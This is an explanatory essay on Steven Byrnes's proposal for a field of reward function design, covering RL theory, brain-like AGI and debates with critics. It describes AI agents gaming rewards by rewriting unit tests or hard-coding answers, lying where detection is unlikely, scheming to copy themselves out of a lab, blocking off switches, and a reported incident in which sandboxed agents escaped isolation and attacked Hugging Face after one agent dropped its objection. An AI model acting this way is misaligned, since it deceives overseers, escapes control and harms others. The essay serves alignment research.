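# Steven Byrnes's call for a research field of reward function design

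## What Byrnes asked for, and the argument behind it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The code that computes the rewards is the reward function. Researchers usually take it as given, such as the score of a video game or a win or loss at chess. Reward function design is the study of what that code should contain. Steven Byrnes called for a research field of that name on 8 December 2025, in a short pitch titled *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, where he works on AI safety with a focus on the algorithms of the brain. He wants to know which reward function, if any, would make a human-level AI care about people for their own sake, and he thinks almost nobody is trying to find out.

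The argument depends on a distinction between two parts of an RL agent. Rewards often come late. A chess program that gets its only reward at the end of the game needs some other way to judge the twelfth move, so most designs add a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. In the simplest version the agent corrects this estimate after every step, using an error term:

error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

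The discount is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the agent valued its position at 0.5, then made a move that brought no reward but led to a position it values at 0.8, a discount of 0.9 gives an error of 0 + (0.9 × 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.22. The old estimate was too low, so the agent raises it by some fraction of 0.22 and becomes more likely to play that move again. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads backwards from the last move to the moves that prepared it. Some dopamine neurons respond much like this error term, as an essay in Asterisk magazine recounts, and that match did much to make RL respectable as a theory of the brain.

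The programmer writes the reward function, and the agent learns a value function, which it uses to compare plans. "Actor-critic" designs have one component, the actor, that chooses actions and another, the critic, that supplies the values. "Model-based" designs also learn to predict the results of actions, so the agent can judge a plan it has never tried.

Byrnes thinks the human brain runs some version of actor-critic, model-based RL that nobody has yet written as software. In his account, the brain's reward function is its set of innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He places these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he traces every human desire back to them, including the desire for justice. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is built on the same principles and can do whatever people and societies can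 do. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he writes that the source code of such a system would have a "reward function slot" where its programmers could put anything they liked.

### The argument of the post

Laid out in order, the December post has five premises:

1. Future AGI may be an RL agent and not a larger version of today's large language models (LLMs), so somebody should plan for that case.
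2. In an RL agent, a few lines of reward code have an enormous influence on what the agent ends up doing.
3. The wrong reward function would leave a powerful agent callously indifferent to whether people live or die, its own programmers among them.
4. Nobody knows the right reward function.
5. RL researchers and brain researchers both study how a learner uses its rewards, and both neglect what the rewards should be.

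Byrnes illustrates the influence of reward code with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it becomes superhuman at Reversi (also sold as Othello). If the two signs are swapped and the rest of the program is unchanged, it becomes superhuman at losing, which Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi", a different game with its own strategy. His introductory series has a similar example with MuZero, a later DeepMind program. He writes that if its reward function always returns zero, MuZero will produce random outputs forever and "won't start fighting for justice".

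Both examples are sound, but a board game is the easy case because its rules define winning exactly, so the programmer can write the goal in a line of code. No one has a comparable line for caring about people. Byrnes thinks the training environment and other design choices matter alongside the reward code. He expects the environment to matter less than a hopeful designer might think, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after release and settle into whatever habits suited its drives and the real world. He compares it to a grown child in a distant city who finds that other habits fit better than the ones the parents enforced.

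Byrnes only hints at an argument for the claim of indifference, saying that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. He writes more about neglect. By his estimate, a 300-page RL textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and 299½ pages on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in "NeuroAI", the part of neuroscience that exchanges ideas with AI. Researchers there focus on the cortex and basal ganglia, which do the learning, and hardly anyone asks about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issue the rewards. Several prominent people have at least sketched a reward function for a future AGI: David Silver and Rich Sutton together, Yann LeCun, and (for a related idea) Jeff Hawkins. Byrnes calls all of these analyses cursory and flawed, but he congratulates the four on having a proposal at all.

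Byrnes's proposed field is at the intersection of biology, AI and alignment (the effort to give an AI the motives its designers intended). In biology, researchers would try to explain how the human reward function at least sometimes produces compassion and respect for norms. Byrnes has hypotheses about this but says they need far more experimental data, especially wiring maps of the relevant circuits. In AI, he wants new kinds of reward function, because he thinks researchers have taken too narrow a view of what a reward function can look like. A proof that no suitable reward function exists would also count as progress.

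The January 2026 revision of Byrnes's introductory series lists reward function design as the eighth concrete research programme he endorses. He gives it four stars out of five for priority, or five when the work aims squarely at alignment. He pairs it with the older project of reverse-engineering human social instincts because, he argues, RL theory lacks the vocabulary to describe how those instincts work. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said he had spent six months translating his conclusions about the brain back into the terms of RL, which he called "kind of a forgotten backwater these days".

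### How neglected is the question?

The evidence in the post is impressionistic. Byrnes estimates the contents of a typical textbook and names a few proposals he finds weak, but he does not survey the literature. He concedes that the field, though tiny, already has some ideas, and he wants dozens more. Among the existing ideas he counts curiosity rewards, which reward an agent for meeting things it cannot yet predict; reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress towards a distant goal; and inverse RL, which works out a reward function by watching what people do. Curiosity rewards and reward shaping are meant to make agents learn faster, so they have little bearing on his worry about callousness. Inverse RL is more relevant because it aims to recover what humans want, and a reader who rates that work highly will find his complaint of neglect exaggerated.

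On the neuroscience side, the Asterisk essay supports Byrnes's main point. It divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that AI has largely mastered the first two while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". But its author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. The essay also cites much laboratory work on the regions Byrnes says NeuroAI ignores. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. David Anderson's group at Caltech has traced a hypothalamic circuit that gates mating. A 2023 cell atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus,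 midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there.

So experimental neuroscientists do study the biological reward function, one circuit at a time. Byrnes seems to be right that the missing step is translating a circuit diagram into something an AI researcher could write as code. His complaint was about AI-adjacent neuroscience, so the mouse experiments do not refute it.

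Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and a prominent figure in that area, has since taken up a similar theme. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that AI safety should learn from the way a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system. He opens with an incident of July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly sealed off from the rest. They broke out of isolation and began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the group should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it dropped the objection and went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador says a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the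 fact changes what it does. By those definitions, the agents knew and did not care. This is close to Byrnes's fear of callous AI, though Zador reaches it from the behaviour of deployed technology instead of from RL theory. The article shows interest in the question among neuroscientists, but an opinion article does not amount to a research field.

### Will future AI be an RL agent?

Much of the urgency depends on the first premise, for which Byrnes gives three reasons. First, human brains are the only known general intelligence, and he considers them RL agents. Second, he says language models fall short of general intelligence. Third, people are building RL agents anyway.

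Byrnes admits that his claim about the brain is contested. When a commenter asked why neuroscientists believe that the brain works by RL, he answered that the matter is "definitely controversial" and that much of the dispute is about the definition. The brain does not use RL if the term means the algorithms that computer scientists currently publish under that label. But the term can also mean anything with the properties of Thorndike's law of effect, the old psychological finding that animals repeat what has brought them satisfaction. In that sense, RL was a term for animal learning before AI researchers borrowed it. The argument for the new field does not depend on settling the definition, because it requires only that innate signals train what a person comes to want and that engineers could copy the arrangement.

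His comparison with driving is weaker. A person learns to drive with minimal instruction and about 30 hours of practice, using a brain design 100,000 years older than the car. Teaching a machine to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters under the post replied that the 30 hours leave out most of the effort involved. One put the true total at billions of person-years and tens of millions of deaths, because people have spent over a century redesigning vehicles, signs, rules and roads around human abilities, and because a learner has already watched others drive for more than a dozen years. Another commenter separated the contributions of evolution, everyday experience, road design and reward functions, and concluded that reward functions explain little of the gap. A new immigrant who speaks no English, for example, cannot pass the British theory test, for reasons unrelated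 to innate drives.

Byrnes partly answers this in his introductory series, where he rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining". He believes that the cortex starts life with nothing useful in it and learns from scratch, though he acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree. Even if he is right about the cortex, his answer does not address the learner's childhood or the redesigned roads. The comparison still suggests that brains learn from less practice than machines do, but it does not show that the difference comes from RL.

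In the December post, Byrnes also says flatly that humans can found and run companies and LLMs cannot. In January he made the test more exact. An AI would have to write a business plan, found the company, and grow it over some years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without any human intervention. He wrote that models of that time fell "wildly, comically short" and compared them to people who need angels to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

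That picture has quickly become dated. In February, Shapira told Byrnes about coding agents that finished in half an hour what would have taken an engineer a weekend, and about measurements suggesting that agents could handle tasks several hours long, perhaps fourteen. Byrnes conceded that he would have guessed lower if forced to guess beforehand. He also withdrew the word "plateau". The summary of their previous conversation, Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives his view as being that LLMs would plateau before becoming truly dangerous. Byrnes now said the term had never been right, since chess engines have not plateaued either. He expects that LLMs will never match a brain on certain axes. By late 2026, the strongest agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The attack on Hugging Face required hundreds of agents to sustain a joint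 effort for days without anyone assigning the tasks, and LLMs have settled open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. None of these feats amounts to building a billion-dollar company, but the need for angels, which was supposed to mark a deep difference in kind, is shrinking.

Byrnes replied in two posts in July 2026, shifting the question from what LLMs can do to where their abilities come from. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* discusses reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a form of training that had become very fashionable. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Byrnes grants that this contributes a lot to LLMs' abilities, but he says imitation of human text contributes far more.

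Part of his argument compares how much information a model gets from imitation and from RL. A model that learns by imitation, which here means predicting text, gets a correction at every word, whereas an RL attempt may run to thousands of words and end in a single pass or fail. He estimates that even if RL used half of the computing power in training, it might supply 0.01 percent of the information. He also gives an invented example of a task that an untrained network would complete once in 10^100 tries. Imitation raises the rate to one in a thousand, and RL raises it from there to 90 percent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation has contributed 322 bits and RL about 10.

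The rest of Byrnes's case is empirical and, by his own account, less secure. The reasoning that models write out before answering is still mostly legible, though RL generally does nothing to keep it legible. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when an RL-trained model could solve a problem, the same model without that training could generally solve it too, given up to a thousand or so tries. Byrnes warns that such experiments used open models that are now out of date. He also cites Liu and colleagues, who reported in the same year that a model given long RL training solved problems the original model never did, though he doubts they proved it.

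Other accounts of LLM training give some support. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats LeCun's old analogy, in which learning from raw data is the cake, supervised training is the icing and RL is the cherry on top, but adds that RL may take a larger share of the compute for agents than the analogy suggests. A 2025 conference paper, *RL in Name Only?*, argues that the usual RL setup for language models simplifies the problem so much that it doesn't quite need RL methods.

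The commenters' best objection was that some bits of information matter more than others. The pastry a certain bakery is known for has no bearing on safety, while a model's goals and habits of reasoning may take up very little information and matter more than anything else. Byrnes answered that imitation also supplies something like goals, since a model trained only on text will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. When another reader asked why companies would devote a fifth of their computing power to such an inefficient method, he reworded a heading that had said an hour of RL contributes far less to a model's capabilities. It now says that the hour conveys far less information. The correction was fair, though it weakens his argument. Measuring how much information training conveys supports the view that LLMs get their concepts and most of their manners from people, but it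 can't show which part of training determines whether an agent will break a rule to get a high score.

Byrnes thinks LLMs are relatively nice because they are trained by imitation, and that RL dilutes this effect. He writes that if RL is as small a part of training as he says and already causes visible misbehaviour, that is a bad sign for models that will get more RL.

The second July post, *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, sets LLMs aside as mostly a different subject and restates the first premise as a conditional: if someone builds AGI from an algorithm that chooses its actions by RL or by searching through plans, the AGI will tend to be ruthless unless they first find a much better reward function. Byrnes then lists groups trying to build AGI this way: Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab, LeCun's AMI Labs, and on the brain-inspired side Numenta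 and his own employer, Astera. This argument is stronger than the driving comparison or the company test because it doesn't depend on a limit to what LLMs can do. It needs only some chance that one of these efforts will succeed.

One commenter on the December post had already suggested a different fix, to stop treating LLMs as a separate subject. In the commenter's view, pretraining, the long first phase of imitation, gives a model a range of potential behaviour, and RL selects what the model actually does, so most of alignment happens during RL. The reward in such training can be elaborate. For example, a company writes a specification or a constitution, and a second model interprets it to produce the score. But the commenter wrote that most research examines the few reward schemes already in use, and that hardly anyone tries different ones and compares the results, or even theorises about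 what they would do.

If that is right, the neglect Byrnes complains of extends to the systems companies are selling now, and the question of what to reward matters even without a change of paradigm. But the Asterisk essay, though enthusiastic, accepts that his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if sufficiently large LLMs are enough. Researchers can also vary the rewards of a language model today, while they have no brain-like AGI to experiment on. Byrnes would not expect the results to carry over, because he writes that the two are "profoundly different algorithm classes", and in his view the good behaviour of one is no evidence about the other.

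## Why Byrnes expects ordinary reward functions to produce deceptive agents

If a programmer wants an honest agent and writes a reward function that subtracts points for lying, the code can respond only to evidence of lying, such as an overseer's complaint or a failed check. In practice, it subtracts points for getting caught. Much of Byrnes's pessimism comes from this difference between penalizing lying and penalizing getting caught, which he explores in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025).

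In an invented example, an agent earns 1 point for an honest answer. It earns 3 for a lie, which makes its work look better than it is, but loses 10 points if the lie is detected. If p is the chance of detection, a lie earns 3 − 10p points on average, so lying earns more than honesty when p is below 20 percent.

Now suppose overseers catch 60 percent of lies on half of the agent's tasks and 5 percent on the other half. An agent that cannot tell the tasks apart faces an average detection rate of 32.5 percent. Lying would earn it −0.25 points per task on average, so it does better by being honest, which earns 1 point. An agent that can tell them apart will lie only on the tasks that are hard to check, where lying earns 2.5 points on average, and be honest on the rest. It averages 1.75 points per task, compared with 1 for constant honesty.

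Ordinary value learning is enough to produce this policy. Each undetected lie brings more reward than the agent expected, which raises the value it assigns to lying in similar situations. A heavier penalty makes lying pay less often but doesn't eliminate the incentive. With a fine of 100 points, lying still pays when the chance of detection is below 2 percent. Under the same reward function, an agent that predicts detection poorly therefore ends up honest, while one that predicts it well learns to lie selectively.

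### From undetected lies to scheming

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts. He thinks almost every reward function in the literature is behaviorist. For agents that play Atari games or Go, programmers reward an outcome such as a high score. Chatbot developers train a second model on examples of good and bad behaviour to score the chatbot's text. Curiosity rewards are an exception, since they depend on what the agent can predict, but Byrnes thinks they make alignment harder. He believes a safe reward would have to respond to the agent's thoughts in some other way.

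Byrnes argues that overseers cannot catch every infraction, especially borderline ones such as leaving out an awkward fact that may not have been worth mentioning. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" only some of the time, but consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". He expects the agent to end up with the second motive and to extend it from small infractions to large ones it has never had the opportunity to commit before.

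His standard example is an AI in a laboratory that would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it were sure of success. The copy would then gather money and power by any means necessary. Having a copy outside the laboratory would help the AI with almost any goal. If training had left the AI wanting to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. If the AI wanted reward, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

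Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something equally drastic. An agent that never finds a chance, and so behaves well forever, still counts as a schemer. He compares it to a small boy who gets a thrill from climbing trees and says he would like to go to outer space. Nobody has to work to keep the boy off a rocket, but his parents would have had to follow him around constantly to stop him from acquiring the wish. The claim is about what the agent would like to do, so it is more modest than a prediction of catastrophe. It is also harder to test, because a schemer would deny scheming if asked.

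Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because RL often fails to find the most rewarding strategy available. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), a version of the argument five times as long, he wrote that he had long been confused about the question.

### The best counterarguments

Byrnes answers eight objections. The most natural is that developers could train the agent with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish it whenever it misbehaves. He recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. Byrnes argues that the agent has separate concepts for breaking rules successfully and for getting caught. A honeypot teaches it that this particular opportunity was a case of getting caught, but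 it still wants to break rules successfully, just as a customer who gets a bad scone learns about that scone and still likes good ones.

The scone is a better analogy than the prisoner, who wanted freedom before he saw the prison. An AI's desires would form during the training that contains the honeypots. The prisoner's case shows that punishment can fail to remove an established desire, which is different from failing to prevent one. Whether punishment prevents a desire would depend on how much early misbehaviour goes undetected. Byrnes doesn't estimate this and says only that perfect detection seems impossible.

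Another objection is that learning systems often favour simple patterns, and "follow the rules" is a simpler motive than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that MuZero's value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. A preference for simplicity might decide between two motives that earn equal reward, but the agent in his scenario has learned from its own experience that the exception earns more. In the numerical example, the exception earns an extra 1.5 points on every task that is hard to check.

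Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised further objections in the comments. He argued that developers reward actions over a limited period, currently a short one, so an agent should want power only if power increases its reward within that period. Byrnes answered that this limit would not apply to a brain-like AGI, because people judge plans by their imagined consequences, however distant. He gave the example of his ten-year-old, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan. Byrnes also rejects MONA, a DeepMind method that trains agents to optimise only over short periods, because he thinks it would make them too weak to be useful. He worries that such training could also produce long-term desires by accident, though he agreed with Shah that this is only a reason to think things might go wrong.

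Shah's other objection concerned AI overseers. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had suggested in 2022 that the reward function should get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes replied that the overseers would still miss something, and would scheme too without a solution to scheming. Shah thought this unfair. He wrote that the overseers only have to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them, and that developers could start from a trustworthy human and use each aligned assistant to help supervise the next. Byrnes then toned down a passage describing a smooth slope from minor misbehaviour to egregious scheming, and conceded that AI assistants might keep an agent from sliding too far down it.

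The arithmetic partly supports Shah. Overseers don't need perfect detection to make honesty the best policy throughout training, as long as they keep the detection rate above 20 percent on every task. But an agent trained this way may have learned only that lying earns less reward. If it later expects a detection rate of 5 percent, its behaviour depends on whether it values honesty or merely fears the overseers. Byrnes expects fear, because both motives earned the same reward during training.

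### Gaming the reward and misjudging the goal

The undetected lie is an example of specification gaming, one of two failures that Byrnes describes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In specification gaming, the reward function gives reward for behaviour its designer did not want. For example, a programmer might reward a coding agent for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. The agent can get full reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports a pass. The value function is working properly here, since it has correctly learned that tampering earns reward.

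In goal misgeneralization, the value function and the reward function agree in situations familiar from training but can disagree in new ones. The agent judges an untried plan by its learned values alone. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug because their learned values count addiction as bad, even though the brain's reward function would score the drug as very good. Some people even alter the reward itself. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, or an opioid addict may take naltrexone.

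Avoiding drugs is sensible, but Byrnes asks the reader to see it as a failure from the position of the programmer who wrote the reward function. The programmer's agent foresees how a reward would change its desires and acts to prevent the change, and it will do this even if its desires are bad.

A disappointing reward normally corrects a mistaken value function only after the agent has acted. That correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to an outside server or edited its own reward function. The same limit applies to the programmers' usual method of training an agent, watching it, switching it off if it misbehaves, and trying again with a different reward. Byrnes expects this method to work well until an agent is good enough at planning to treat the off switch as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects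 its programmers to intervene will hide anything that might make them do so.

If he is right, companies could profit from deceptive agents without seeing any sign of the danger. One commenter disputed this, arguing that agents which game their rewards will write fake papers and broken code, so companies will have to solve specification gaming before they can sell anything very capable. Byrnes answered that a customer could wait to press a reward button until the results were beyond doubt. People can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. An agent trained this way could earn large sums until it became able to seize the button. The commenter thought that so much human checking would remove most of the value of automation. That objection is fairly weak for projects with a clear result, such as money in a bank account. Byrnes himself says that relying on human checking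 fails for alignment research, where people are easily persuaded by wrong answers.

### When should the desires stop changing?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes examines whether designers could keep an agent from learning to exploit its reward function by stopping the training sooner. He distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact without gaining a new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. Rewards drive the changes in desire, and the longer they do so, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. In principle, a programmer could stop the changes in desire while letting the agent continue to learn facts.

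Byrnes doubts that stopping training early would prevent deception. Engineers often stop early on the theory that a model learns the simple, true pattern before it starts to fit the noise. But "don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught first, because getting caught is directly connected to something the agent can observe, the other person's annoyance. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong motive.

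Stopping also creates new problems, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. The agent's final desires may depend on accidents, such as which experiences came first. Byrnes worries more about how a fixed desire will apply to a changing world. If designers found the concept of human flourishing inside an AI and made it permanently attractive, the AI would have only old associations for judging whether some strange new technology counts as flourishing, and these might conflict. A person facing the same question keeps consulting innate feelings about the technology. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some associations of helpfulness and clashes with others.

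A commenter objected that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection in a footnote. He wrote that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so most strange scenarios are not truly new to a language model, whereas the modern world would have been truly new to an ancient Egyptian. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his prediction hard to check, because any scenario a tester writes may already resemble something in the training text.

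On this view, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming are opposite risks, because the first occurs when desires go wrong for lack of updating and the second occurs when updates make them worse. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes restated the problem as a dilemma about "visceral reactions", the immediate feelings that mark a thought as good or bad. If the updates continue, the agent can learn to exploit them. If they stop, the agent's concepts keep changing as it learns, and the old lessons no longer mean what they used to.

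He pairs this with a dilemma about values in general. Locking in a value such as "torture is bad" prevents moral growth and makes the AI brittle, but if designers lock in nothing, they can't predict what the AI will eventually want. Byrnes writes that he kept rejecting one approach for the first kind of problem and its replacement for the second, until he accepted that both dilemmas are unavoidable and would face humanity even without AGI. He tentatively chooses to let the updating continue and lock in little, as humans already do. He would trust the AGI to foresee threats to its important values and protect them, much as a person avoids an addictive drug. This works only if the values are good by the time the agent can defend them, which makes the design of the reward function even more important.

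Byrnes had earlier associated halted updating with a lack of ruthlessness, but in the same post he says he now thinks that halted updating by itself produces phobias and risk aversion.

### A test case: Silver and Sutton's proposal

Byrnes has applied these arguments to a proposal by two leading RL researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025). In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that agents will learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world. They think human ratings hold such agents back, because people who judge ideas in advance will mark down good ones they do not appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits, or a user's report that a cake tasted good.

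A single measured signal would not make an assistant that follows arbitrary instructions, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward function that adapts. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns a single number as the reward. When the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so the system optimises user feedback at the upper level and the measured signals at the lower one. Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit because, if an agent started turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that autonomous agents will increase certain risks.

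Byrnes begins with the fitness example, in which an agent could raise the numbers by forcing the user to exercise on pain of death, drugging the user to lengthen sleep, or strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding feedback gives the agent a reason to coerce or alter the person who provides it. He imagines the two-level design as a system that picks the best mixture of a hundred signals, and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because every available mixture would make a powerful agent dangerous. He acknowledges that the description of this design is vague and that he may have misread it.

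His examples do not prove that every mixture is bad, and Silver and Sutton offered a sketch in a chapter mostly about capabilities, but the weakness he identifies is serious. Their safety argument relies on people noticing a problem and correcting the reward, and they do not explain why a capable agent would keep allowing these corrections. The paperclip case works only if the agent does not block the distress signals.

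Sutton replied on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Sutton's general position has not softened. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he told a Shanghai conference in September 2025 that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that those who benefit from the fear stoke it. Silver had said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes has similarly criticised LeCun and Hawkins for either dismissing the danger of extinction or thinking an inadequate plan would deal with it.

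### Can any single number be safe?

A commenter on the December post was more pessimistic than Byrnes, arguing that a very capable agent that heavily optimises one number in an open-ended world will be driven to extreme solutions, however clever the number's design. The commenter concluded that designers should treat the reward as one tool among several, alongside pretraining, constraints on the environment, multiple objectives and methods for inspecting the agent's internals.

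Byrnes answers such doubts by pointing to the human brain. He thinks the parts of its reward function that matter for kindness are not especially complicated, yet people sometimes turn out good. Much of the complexity in human values comes from a lifetime of learning and thought, which an AGI could do for itself. The drug example also supports him, since it suggests that a capable agent need not maximise its reward. But people have never had the power he expects AGI to have, so we cannot infer from them that a similar reward function would stay safe under much stronger optimisation. He does not claim to know of a reward function that would. In a discussion under *Reward Function Design* (2025), his starter pack for the proposed field, he wrote that theorists must first find a family of reward functions with some good members, and that trial and error could then help set the details.

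Another commenter, writing under the scheming post, thought statisticians had solved the problem decades ago. The commenter proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract a large margin, say five standard deviations, from any plan whose score is highly uncertain. The agent would then investigate strange plans cautiously before trying them. This might well discourage wild schemes, but it would do little about undetected lies, because a reward function that has given 3 points for such lies a thousand times would estimate little uncertainty about the next one.

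### What trained systems have shown

Specification gaming is common in real systems. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely hard-code the expected answers to test cases, train on the test set and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to a general drive to do well in training and evaluations. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model, partly because such a model may be gamed in large-scale RL.

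Byrnes does not count all this as evidence of scheming. He wrote that the lies of OpenAI's o3 model were "really obvious" and that developers know how to remove obvious behaviour. In April 2025 he expected the large companies to correct o3's dishonesty very soon and without new ideas. Redwood's description suggests that the wider habit has been harder to remove. Even where such corrections succeed, they may work by penalising the lies that developers notice. If his argument is right, this will teach a sufficiently capable agent to tell lies that are harder to detect.

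The attack on Hugging Face went well beyond tampering with tests, but it is poor evidence of the patient concealment Byrnes describes, because the agent that objected did so in writing.

The later steps of his argument are still extrapolation. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and none of these cases shows an agent that learned from small undetected infractions to want a large one. *Physics of RL* (2026) offers a mathematical toy model in which more varied RL training makes an agent more likely to reason explicitly about reward, but presents the link to real training as a hypothesis. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the old failures will "come roaring back" after language models, because programmers will again have to write what they want as code instead of plain language.

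## How human social drives are thought to produce kindness

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes human social instincts as an apparent "existence proof" that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, even if nearly every reward function in the literature leads to scheming. In his account, people are RL agents, yet they mostly do not lie and steal whenever they could get away with it.

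Byrnes is unsatisfied with the explanation that people are merely too dim or unreflective to be ruthless. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he guesses that about 99 percent of people want to follow norms for their own sake and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. Some of these exceptions are very capable, which suggests that kindness comes from a particular part of the human design and not from intelligence in general.

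The human example shows only that such a reward function can work in a human body, after a human childhood. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives a second argument for starting with human social drives. He argues that sufficiently human-like AGIs can presumably bring about a good future if humans can, and that if humans can't, the future is bleak whatever anyone builds.

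### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules specified by the genes and issues the rewards.

This division makes social feelings hard to explain. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. You would immediately feel a thrill, but if the admirer were Fang, you would feel something different. But your genes cannot contain a rule about Xiu. The cortex forms its own concepts during life and stores them without labels, in entries that Byrnes imagines as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The hypothalamus must somehow respond to the right patterns even though it cannot interpret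 them. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how internal symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

Byrnes says the problem had stumped him since 2019. In a 2022 chapter of his introductory series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he offered only examples of the kind of algorithm to look for. In 2024, he proposed an actual circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

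### The proposed circuit

The circuit begins with crude innate detectors in the brainstem. Some animals react from birth to a slithering shape or a rotten smell, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of them also have detectors for their own species. In humans these respond to faces, voices, gait and touch. When one fires, it switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means "I am thinking of a person".

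A learned predictor, probably in or near the amygdala, takes cortical activity as input and learns to predict the signal that the innate detectors trigger. After enough encounters with people, it recognises the cortical patterns that go with them. Its output can then trigger the signal without the detectors, so thinking of an absent friend has some of the effect of having that friend in the room.

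If this predictor learned all the time, it would soon stop responding to thoughts of an absent friend, because the detectors wouldn't register anyone during those thoughts. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brainstem sets the learning rate to zero unless the senses detect a person. At other times the predictor still produces output but doesn't learn. A reflex also pulls attention towards whatever set off a detector. Without this reflex, someone who noticed a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift might learn to fear her.

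The brain also needs to detect how the other person feels, and Byrnes thinks it does this by reusing what it has learned about its own feelings. The cortex models the state of the body, and another predictor learns to translate that model into signals the Steering Subsystem can use, such as pain or pleasure. This predictor learns only while someone is paying attention to their own body. But when the "thinking of a person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. During that time, the cortex's model of feelings shifts to match the person in view, and the predictor produces signals for that person's apparent feelings as if they were one's own.

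Byrnes's example is a tyrannical boss named Zoe. One predictor, which learned from visual input, signals alarm when she approaches because meetings with her go badly. A second responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. The hypothalamus receives both signals and can treat them differently.

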